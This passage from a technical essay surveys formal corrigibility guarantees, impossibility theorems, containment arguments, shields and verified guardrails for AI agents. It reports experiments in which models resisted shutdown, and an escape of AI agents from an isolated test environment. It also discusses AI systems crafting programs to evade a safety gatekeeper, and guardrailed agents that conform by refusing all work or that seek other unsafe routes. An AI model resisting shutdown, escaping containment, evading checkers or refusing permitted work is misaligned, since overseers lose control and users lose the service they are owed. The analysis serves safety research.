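P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how much slack the weights leave in the three conditions. In the example they are 580, 580 and 20. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned total score and the true one. The control error ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible score.

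To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, ε_ctrl + 4ε_model must be below about 0.19. Even with perfect planning, the error in the learned score must then be at most 0.047 on a scale from −2,710 to 1,510, or about one part in 90,000. This limit applies to every possible history, although Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error. A model with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong about a rare situation, such as an attempted shutdown.

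Nayebi also measures the control error against the *true* utility, so the error can be small only if training has already produced a nearly optimal assistant. This problem is easy to fix by measuring the error against the learned utility instead. The same reasoning then gives a bound with 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model, so Nayebi's inequality still holds.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible size of the score in one round. In the example, M is 2,710 and the smallest margin is 20, so γ must be below 0.0037. A reward in the next round would then count for less than 0.4% of the same reward now, whereas designers commonly set γ near 0.99. Better weights don't help much, because the fourth weight is always less than a quarter of M, which keeps γ below 1/9.

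Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range when γ is too high. But if the clipping applies equally in every round, it shrinks the margins along with M. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it contains a factor of 1.1 billion.

Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, points towards a better argument. The four safety utilities each test a single step, and waiting automatically satisfies the first in every round. If the assistant always has a move with perfect safety scores, breaking a safety rule loses it at least cα₄ and gains it at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ) on the task, now and later. With B = 10, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every violation loses more than it gains if α₄ is more than 20,000 times α₅. This argument covers an assistant that plans perfectly with the true utilities, so its designers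 would still need a separate bound for learning errors.

Corrigibility does not guarantee good results either. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. A corrigible assistant asks, gets approval and does harm. For a human who refuses whenever shutdown looks better, Nayebi derives a guarantee of net benefit over many rounds, but it requires the expected task utility in every safe round to be at least B, the highest value possible. Even then, the formula allows no error, so the guarantee is vacuous for any assistant that learns imperfectly.

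### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P halts, so a program that could decide this for every agent would solve the halting problem. The result does not rule out a proof about one particular agent.

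The question becomes decidable if the checker examines only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi proposes a fast randomised test that runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. The stated goal is to establish that this probability is zero, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. The test is sound when neither the agent nor the environment is random, since the probability is then either 0 or 1. Even then, a correct result doesn't rule out violations after the last step checked.

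### What is left to training

The first version of Nayebi's paper calls the framework "implementable" and suggests how to estimate each utility for a language model. For instance, it suggests measuring deference by how likely the model is to produce the token that ends its output. The revised version describes a "complete formal solution" in the off-switch game but says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". The revised description is fairer, because the theorems assume an agent that maximises the weighted sum and do not show that training produces one. A commenter on Nayebi's summary accepts the formal result but thinks the challenge is getting a real AI to treat the safety utilities as short-term rules.

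Experiments suggest that whether a language model obeys a shutdown request depends a good deal on how the request is made. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which a script displayed a warning that the model would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. These models are no longer the strongest, and the tests involved one harmless task. The results are evidence about particular trained systems, and neither Nayebi's theorem nor Thornley's can replace such evidence.

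### Why the impossibility results leave the requirements standing

An impossibility theorem of this kind covers a class of agents K. It establishes that no agent in K meets the requirements φ:

¬∃x (K(x) ∧ φ(x))

To show that the requirements are unrealisable, one would have to prove ¬∃x φ(x), which also covers agents outside K. For example, no controller without a methane sensor can satisfy the repaired rules for the mine pump, but the rules are still realisable. Similarly, Thornley's First Theorem does not rule out agents that violate one of its premises, and Nayebi's impossibility result does not rule out agents that do not value forged rewards.

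The distinction disappears if the requirements themselves force the agent into K. Soares and colleagues noticed that this happens if usefulness means behaving *exactly* like an agent that maximises U_N until someone presses the button. Whenever building an obedient successor would yield slightly less U_N than building a disobedient one, the agent must build the disobedient one to meet the usefulness requirement, but the successors requirement forbids this, so no design can satisfy both.

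Nayebi avoids this conflict by requiring usefulness only subject to the other requirements. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that puts protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down. In the one-round game, Nayebi's switch utility gives the assistant no reason to do this, because waiting already scores 0, the maximum.

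## Agents that exist in mathematics but cannot be run or checked

An agent can meet every requirement in a mathematical model even if no computer could run it. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner for a world with unlimited computation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that repeatedly picks an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy picks each action based on the history so far, so it is a strategy in the sense used for realisability.

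The agent doesn't know its environment. It therefore considers a huge class of possible environments, roughly all those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. It gives each environment ν a weight w_ν greater than 0 and averages their predictions:

ξ = Σ w_ν ν

AIXI is a policy that maximises expected total discounted reward under the mixture ξ. A policy that satisfies this definition exists because there are finitely many actions and observations and the total discounted reward is bounded, but no program can compute one.

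Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as originally defined, is not even "limit computable". A limit-computable function has a program that keeps printing better guesses and eventually gets as close as we like, although we may never know when. One obstacle is ties. If two actions are equally good, either will do, but a program that compares ever more precise estimates may never find out that they are equal. The other is that the original formula for expected reward counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. With a different formula, and a policy that may fall short of the best by a small amount ε, the agent becomes limit computable. It is still not computable. (The negative results hold for particular choices of the weights.)

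If the agent lives for a fixed number of cycles, say 1,000, the best policy fits into a finite table, so there is a program that looks up each action in that table. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every lifetime. So a program for a strategy may exist even if no one has a method for finding it.

### A definition followed by a witness

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, also define an ideal, but they then give an algorithm that meets it. Their subject is uncertainty about logic, such as how confident to be that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before calculating it. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the probability of φ on day n is the price of a share that day. The definition has three other parts:

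- A deductive process produces a growing list of theorems.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.
- A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit, over all days and all assignments of truth values consistent with the theorems listed by then.

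A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Suppose shares in "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents. A trader that buys one every day exploits this market, because each share earns a guaranteed 50-cent profit once the theorem has been proved.

The traders react to the prices, so it isn't obvious that any prices meet the criterion. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. The continuity condition rules this out, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

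The algorithm has four steps:

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program when it exceeds the time that its polynomial allows. The list then contains every efficient trader and no others.
2. **Limit their losses.** For every trader k and every budget of b dollars, scale down the trades so that the trader can never lose more than b.
3. **Combine them into one firm.** Multiply the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and add them all up. The members' combined losses are then at most $2, so if one member's gains are unlimited, the firm's are too.
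4. **Set prices against the firm.** On day n, search for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

Step 4 works only if such prices exist. To show that they do, we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it can't make a profit. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries rational prices until it finds some that make the firm's possible gain small enough.

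The firm therefore gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar over all days. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does. The algorithm therefore satisfies the definition, and a computer could in principle run it.

However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, against a firm that keeps growing. A better algorithm might be faster, but the criterion itself causes some of the delay. Suppose we could calculate, for every sentence and every ε, a deadline by which the price must exceed 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines. We would eventually either find a proof or see the price miss a deadline, because the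 price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability for any theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so nobody can calculate these deadlines for any market that meets the criterion.

### Three definitions that no system meets together

Some sets of definitions have no instance at all. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

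| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Every answer that the system gives with non-zero probability is correct |
| Trusted by a group H | Everyone in H assumes that the system is accurate |
| Human-level reasoning | If a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves it with non-zero probability |

They prove that no system has all three. Let A be a system that reads a program and answers "well-behaved", meaning that the program halts on every input, "not well-behaved" or "don't know". From A's code, they construct a program G. It takes as input a program P and a record T, and does the following:

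1. It checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and answering "well-behaved". If not, G stops.
2. Otherwise, it runs P on the input (P, T) and outputs something different from the result.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only when P is certain to halt. But A can never answer "well-behaved" about G. If it did, there would be a record T of that answer, and on the input (G, T), G would have to output something different from its own output. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can therefore prove that G is well-behaved, even though A cannot give this answer.

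The result depends heavily on the exact definitions. Under them, a single failure means that system A lacks human-level reasoning, even if it solves every problem that anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case. On any fixed, finite list of problems, a table of the correct answers is accurate, can be trusted and does as well as any human.

In another respect, the definition of human-level reasoning is very lenient. A program that tosses a coin to choose between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" qualifies on this task, because it answers every problem correctly half the time.

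The theorem's meaning also depends on how trust is defined. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, so people who don't make this assumption cannot use it. A second AI system that makes the same assumption could use the proof just as well as a human, so the theorem does not show that humans reason better than machines.

If A always halts, then even if it only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which A always abstains. Training a new version of A to recognise G does not avoid the problem, because the same construction gives a new program for the new version. The result also extends from halting to safety. If A checks whether programs enter harmful states, and A itself always halts and never enters one, then A cannot have all three properties for this task.

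### Safety as a claim about infinitely many cases

Let V(P, x, s) mean that the program P, given the input x, commits a violation within s steps. We can check any single case by running P for s steps. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) compare two statements, which in this notation are:

- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s V(P, x, s)
- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬V(P, x, s)

One bad input is enough to show that an agent violates its specification. The claim that an agent satisfies its specification covers every input and every length of run, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it. A proof can, because it can cover infinitely many cases at once.

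Kang and Kim cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. An AI system that is good at choosing tests will find more faults, but Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search with a limited number of attempts misses the violations in infinitely many unsafe programs.

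Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

### The containment argument and the reply

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. Suppose an algorithm Harm(R, D) could always tell whether running the program R on the input D will harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that first simulates T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.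 (Nayebi's proof that no program can check every agent for corrigibility uses the same trick.)

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They define containment as a control strategy that blocks the machine's actions when they would do harm and allows them otherwise. A strategy that blocked every action would prevent harm but would not count as containment.

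*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers need to check only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The researchers also see no reason why a very capable AI would have to run arbitrary subroutines. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about confining AI, also notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

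Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Engineers have verified operating systems written in general languages, so the point about language is weak. The point about the world is stronger, because a proof that a machine never harms anyone needs a model of the world and a definition of harm, but these difficulties are unrelated to the halting problem.

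Being able to simulate any program also does not make a machine uncontrollable. In the containment proof, the simulation of T is harmless because it is cut off from the world. Suppose the delivery robot above the canal has a computer that can run any program, but its motors accept only moves that end in the Shed or the Yard. If no such command arrives in time, the motors take the robot to the Shed. If the robot starts in either place, it stays out of the canal whatever its programs compute.

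The reply is right about what the theorem rules out, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a capable AI system together with a proof of its safety. The Cambridge researchers themselves warn that complex programs can have unintended consequences.

### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2025) proposes building safety into a system's architecture. Engineers would start from a few components and operations that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which gives infinitely many provably safe systems. They would also ensure that every system halts.

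An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why halting helps in deciding whether an AI is safe. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always halts. Suppose a judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. If every input has L bits, a program can decide whether the network is safe by running it on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge to each output, but this is impractically slow. An input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, has 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take 40 trillion years.

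Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest a filter. The judge checks each output while the system runs, and the filter replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. This works only if every input has at least one acceptable output, as strong satisfiability requires. The assistant that must answer every request without giving a harmful answer fails this condition.

For a system that acts repeatedly, even this condition may not be enough. If a judge rejects only the delivery robot's moves into the canal, the rejection would come too late. The judge has to keep the robot inside the winning region, so someone has to compute that region first. Melo and colleagues recognise that judging single outputs gives no guarantee for an agent that calls a language model in a loop. They propose using a counter, or something similar, to force the agent into a final state after a limited number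 of steps.

Halting does not make a system safe, because a machine can do harm at its first step and then halt. Melo and colleagues (2025) say that halting only makes alignment decidable, and not necessarily in a reasonable time. Requiring a machine to halt also rules out some useful specifications, such as answering requests forever. If another program keeps restarting the machine, the combined system no longer halts.

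### A rulebook for every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such a rulebook can cover every program of each kind without making mistakes:

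| Requirement | All violating programs | All compliant programs |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For the first requirement, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which it happens. The second requirement compares what the program publishes under two different secrets. Outputs that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the rest of it may still appear. For the third requirement, a finite record covers only finitely many requests, and a missing answer may still come.

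Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that makes no mistakes cannot contain such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. So the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the one that checks the rulebook's certificates. People who trust the rulebook can prove that the program is safe, just as people who trust A can prove that G is well-behaved.

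If programs are limited to T steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program up to that limit. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction comes well before the limit, the program has time left to make it wrong.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Among the programs whose safety he could determine, tests of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI system trying to get harmful code past a gatekeeper would have a reason to write these rare programs.

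A short, ordinary program can also be hard to certify. Pérez-Acle's example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by rejecting some safe programs. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs works roughly like this, since it rejects any program it cannot prove safe.

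### What the results mean for building a conforming system

These results bear on different parts of the claim that a conforming system can be built:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI is incomputable | A program that carries out this strategy | Computable agents with less demanding goals |
| Logical induction has an algorithm | The objection that no program meets the criterion | Whether any program meets it at a reasonable cost |
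| Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem | A system with all three properties as defined | Systems that meet weaker definitions |
| Rice's theorem and the containment argument | A checker that is right about every program | A proof about one particular program |
| Pérez-Acle's theorem | Certificates for all safe programs | Certificates for many useful ones |

Panigrahy and Sharan's impossibility result is the only one showing that no system meets the requirements. Undecidable checking does not make safe programs rarer, and the program that Pérez-Acle's rulebook misses is safe. An engineer who can choose the design needs only one useful program with a proof of safety. For specifications in linear temporal logic, synthesis can produce such a program whenever one exists, though it may take an enormous amount of computation. With a trained AI system, the engineer did not choose the program with a proof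 in mind, and a proof may be very hard to find even if the system is safe.

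## Enforcing a specification on a learned system

Engineers can limit what a trained model does even if they cannot prove anything about the model itself. A component called a shield, placed between the model and the world, checks every action the model proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break the specification. The proof that the system meets the specification then concerns only the shield and the part of the world that the specification describes, so it holds whatever the model has learned.

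### From the winning region to a shield

Shields are common in research on reinforcement learning, because the learner would otherwise try dangerous actions along with useful ones. For the delivery robot above the canal, engineers would build a shield in three steps:

1. Compute the winning region, which for this robot is {Shed, Yard}.
2. For each state in the region and each kind of weather, list the moves that lead to a state in the region. From the Shed, the robot may stay or go to the Yard. From the Yard, it may only go to the Shed.
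3. While the robot runs, let the learned model propose each move. If the move is on the list, the robot makes it. If not, the shield substitutes a move that is.

The region is defined so that the list is never empty, so a robot that starts in the Shed or the Yard stays out of the canal even if its model is badly trained. The shield also blocks only the moves it has to, because every blocked move leads out of the region, and from there the weather can force the robot into the canal.

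This robot always knows where it is, but *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds shields for agents that may not know their state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in and permits a move only if it is safe from all of them. If the robot can't tell whether it is in the Shed or the Yard, it may head for the Shed, because that move is safe from both places. With n states there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so 30 states give more than a billion. The paper therefore splits the environment into smaller areas and computes a shield for each.

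Building their shields requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. If this information is wrong, the agent can still die, as the submarine in Seaquest did when its shields relied on the wrong rate of oxygen use.

### When no shield exists

If the robot starts on the Slope and the ground is icy, its only move leads to the Quay, which is outside the region. The list of safe moves is empty, so the shield has nothing to substitute.

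No shield, however well designed, can guarantee that an unrealisable specification is met. A shield and the model behind it together choose outputs from inputs, so they form a strategy. If that strategy met the specification whatever the environment did, the specification would be realisable.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, consider this a common problem and look for short explanations of it. In one of their examples, the environment picks a whole number x at each step, and the shield then picks a whole number y. Two rules apply at every step:

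- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is 2 or more, the current y must be less than x.

The rules are consistent because, for instance, the shield can always output 0 if x is always 3. But if the environment sets x to 1 and then to 2, y must be greater than 1 at the second step because of the earlier value and less than 2 because of the current one, and no whole number satisfies both.

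The tool finds this by searching for environment moves that defeat every possible reply, first over one step, then over two, and so on. For two steps, it solves

∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₀ ∀y₁ ¬(both rules hold)

The answer x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2 is an "unconditional" explanation, because the environment's moves don't depend on the replies. An unconditional explanation shows that the specification is not even strongly satisfiable. The next-input formula, which requires each output to equal the next input, has no such explanation. In such cases, the tool searches for "conditional" explanations, in which each environment move may depend on earlier replies.

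Every unrealisable safety specification in their language has a conditional explanation of some length, but finding one can take a long time. In their experiments, a search for unconditional explanations over 100 steps took less than half a minute. With the faster of two methods, a search for conditional explanations over ten steps took between about six minutes and an hour and a half.

Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a drone that has to reach a goal in gusty wind without hitting obstacles. Its developers train it first and then find that the shield they want is unrealisable. An unconditional explanation shows the wind pushing the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the simulator, the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6, so the drone cannot hold its position against a steady wind at full strength.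 A conditional explanation shows the wind reversing from one step to the next just as the drone recovers. The developers may reasonably rule out such reversals as unrealistic, but they would have to justify assuming that strong wind won't occur.

### Shields under uncertain dynamics

Engineers often don't know the exact probabilities of events or how to rule out every accident. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore require only that the probability of breaking a safety rule stay below a limit p. They estimate a range for each transition probability from sampled data and treat nature as an opponent that can choose any value within the ranges.

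Their shield tracks a "violation budget", the probability of a violation that it can still allow, which starts at p. The shield permits a choice of action only if, in the worst case, the expected budget needed afterwards does not exceed the current budget.

Suppose p is 5%, and a shortcut leads onto thin ice with a probability estimated from the data to be between 10% and 20%. Once on the ice, even the best behaviour breaks the rule with a probability of 20% in the worst case. Everywhere else the risk is 0. The risk of taking the shortcut is then at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the shield permits it. If the data were poorer and the range went up to 30%, the risk could reach 6%. The shield would then forbid taking the shortcut with probability 1, but would still permit tossing a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and a safe path, because the risk would be at most 3%.

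Such a shield exists if the agent can keep the worst-case probability of a violation from the starting state at or below p. This serves as the realisability condition, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not use that word when they define it. If p is 0 and the model is finite, it is equivalent to the usual requirement that the starting state lie in the winning region.

Because the ranges are estimated from data, collecting more samples may make a shield possible even if the environment does not change. More samples narrow the ranges and so improve the worst case, which may then meet a limit that it previously failed. The guarantee holds only at the confidence level with which the ranges contain the true probabilities.

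### Agent-C

A language-model agent acts on the world mostly through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system from December 2025 that checks each call before it takes effect. Developers write rules about the order and content of calls, for example that the agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. The check works as follows:

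1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and their results, and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. Z3, a program that tests whether formulas are satisfiable, determines whether some continuation of the record ends and meets all the rules.
4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the model has to propose another.

A call also fails the check if Z3 does not find an answer in time, so a slow solver makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

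Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. They define conformance as the share of tasks in which the agent follows the rules, and utility as the share in which it follows them and also completes the task. The table gives the results without and with Agent-C:

| Model | Tasks | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
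| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The difference was larger on 34 further tasks in which a user tries to get something the rules forbid. On the retail half of these, Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the rules 23.5% of the time and did the harmful thing the user wanted 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, these figures were again 100% and 0%.

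The perfect conformance follows from the design, because the system blocks whatever the rules count as a violation. The rise in utility is more informative, since blocking calls could easily have lowered it.

Two limits follow from what Agent-C can observe. Its rules cover tool calls but not the final text the agent sends to the user, so it cannot enforce "never give a harmful answer". It also assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools during a run, which a busy shop may not be able to guarantee.

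### Permission to stop and obligations to continue

The solver in Agent-C checks satisfiability, i.e. whether *some* acceptable continuation exists. It can choose the replies to future tool calls as freely as the calls themselves. A shield built from the winning region requires a strategy that works for *every* reply, and whether this difference matters depends on the rules.

Suppose an agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. If the identification fails, the agent can apologise and stop without breaking a rule. More generally, suppose the rules only restrict the agent's own calls based on what has already happened, and the agent may stop at any time. Then making no more calls is a strategy that works against every environment from any point at which the agent has not yet broken a rule. All such points are therefore in the winning region, so checking one step at a time is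 enough.

Now suppose an online shop has these two rules instead:

- If the agent cancels an order, it must later issue a refund for it.
- The agent may issue a refund only after the payment service has confirmed that the customer's account is open.

A customer asks to cancel, and the agent proposes to do so immediately. Agent-C allows the call because the run could still end acceptably, with the service confirming the account and the agent issuing the refund. But the service replies that the account is closed. The agent is now not allowed to issue the refund, or to stop without issuing it. It can keep querying the service, and the solver will accept every query because the next reply could always be different. No step violates the specification, but the run cannot end acceptably if the service keeps giving the same reply.

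Agent-C labels a run that stops with unmet obligations as an error, and the main theorem of Kamath and colleagues covers only runs that end without an error. If the rules contradict one another outright, the solver rejects every call from the start, but it gives no such warning about a sequence of actions whose outcome depends on someone else.

The two rules are still realisable. An agent that checks the account first, and cancels only if it is open, satisfies both if it can then make the refund call. Cancelling before confirming that the account is open takes the agent out of the winning region, just as stepping onto the Slope does for the robot. A shield computed from that region would have blocked the cancellation.

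Even rules without obligations can lead to dead ends in physical systems, because there is often no harmless way to stop. A robot on an icy Slope slides to the Quay whether or not its controller issues another command.

### Conformance by inaction

An agent that is allowed to stop can easily follow its rules without doing anything useful. If it refuses every request, it never opens the wrong order or sends a refund to the wrong account. It follows both kinds of rule in the shop, because it has to give a refund only if it cancels something.

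Real guardrails can come close to this. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 43 long tasks with files and documents. With GPT-5.4-mini, a rule-based monitor named AgentSpec reached 93.0% conformance, but the agent completed only one task and broke a rule in doing so. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard on the retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call, raised conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but lowered utility from 25.5% to 9.6%.

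Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task performance from such blocking the "verifier tax". They describe an experiment in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. In those settings, the agents looked for other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study. They recommend measuring enforcement by the "safe success rate", the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and within the rules, so an agent that refuses everything scores 0.

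A shield does not solve this problem by itself. Carr and colleagues note that it cannot force an agent to reach a goal, because it only removes options. If the robot's model always selects staying in the Shed, the shield will always allow it.

### Behaviours that must remain possible

Gopinath writes the demand for usefulness into the specification by bounding a system's behaviour from both sides:

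L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system is the set of traces the system can produce. All of them must belong to L_max, the set of behaviours the specification permits. L_system must also include all of L_min, the set of behaviours that must remain possible. An agent that refuses everything stays within L_max, but it fails the second requirement if L_min contains a completed task.

The bounds can be compatible only if L_min ⊆ L_max, since no trace can be both required and forbidden. Gopinath points out that this condition is not enough to show that an implementation exists, and the delivery robot illustrates why. Let L_max contain every trace in which the robot stays out of the canal. Let L_min contain one trip in dry weather, from the Shed through the Yard and the Slope to the Quay and back. The robot stays out of the canal on this trip, so L_min ⊆ L_max.

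To make this trip, a robot must step onto the Slope after a few dry days without knowing whether the next two days will also be dry. If they are icy, it slides to the Quay and then into the canal, so L_system also contains a forbidden trace. No robot respects both bounds, even though the required trip is permitted and a robot that stays in the Shed respects the upper bound.

If L_min instead contains only trips to the Yard and back, a shielded robot can respect both bounds. Whether a useful and safe robot exists depends on which trips its owner needs, and determining this requires a calculation about the hill and the weather. Without the lower bound, a robot that never leaves the Shed would always satisfy the specification.

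Gopinath's lower bound is still weak, because it requires each useful trace to be possible but does not require any of them to happen. An assistant that tosses a coin before each request and helps only on heads can still produce every conversation in which it helps. Gopinath acknowledges this and treats reliable service as a separate, stronger requirement that needs assumptions about the environment. "Answer every request" is a requirement of this kind.

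### Soteria

He and colleagues try to avoid dead ends by checking a whole plan before the agent acts. In their system Soteria, a language model first writes a plan as a small program with branches for different tool results. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks three things:

- Every tool call satisfies the conditions for using that tool.
- The plan never reaches a step from which no branch applies, and has no steps that it can never reach.
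- Whichever way the plan ends, it has kept all the rules.

If a check fails, the model gets an error message and up to eight further attempts. A monitor also checks each call while the agent works, because the agent may depart from the plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent how to continue.

The verifier considers every result that a tool's contract allows, whereas Agent-C's solver needs only one favourable result. In the shop, the verifier would reject a plan that cancels first, because that plan ends without a refund if the account is closed, but it would accept a plan that checks the account first. A verified plan is a witness that the agent can handle this task within the rules, as long as the tools behave as their contracts describe. The witness may not be useful, since a plan that halts immediately would pass all three checks.

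The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules. In each cell, the left-hand figure is the best result among an unguarded agent and three other guardrails, and the right-hand figure is Soteria's:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
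| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
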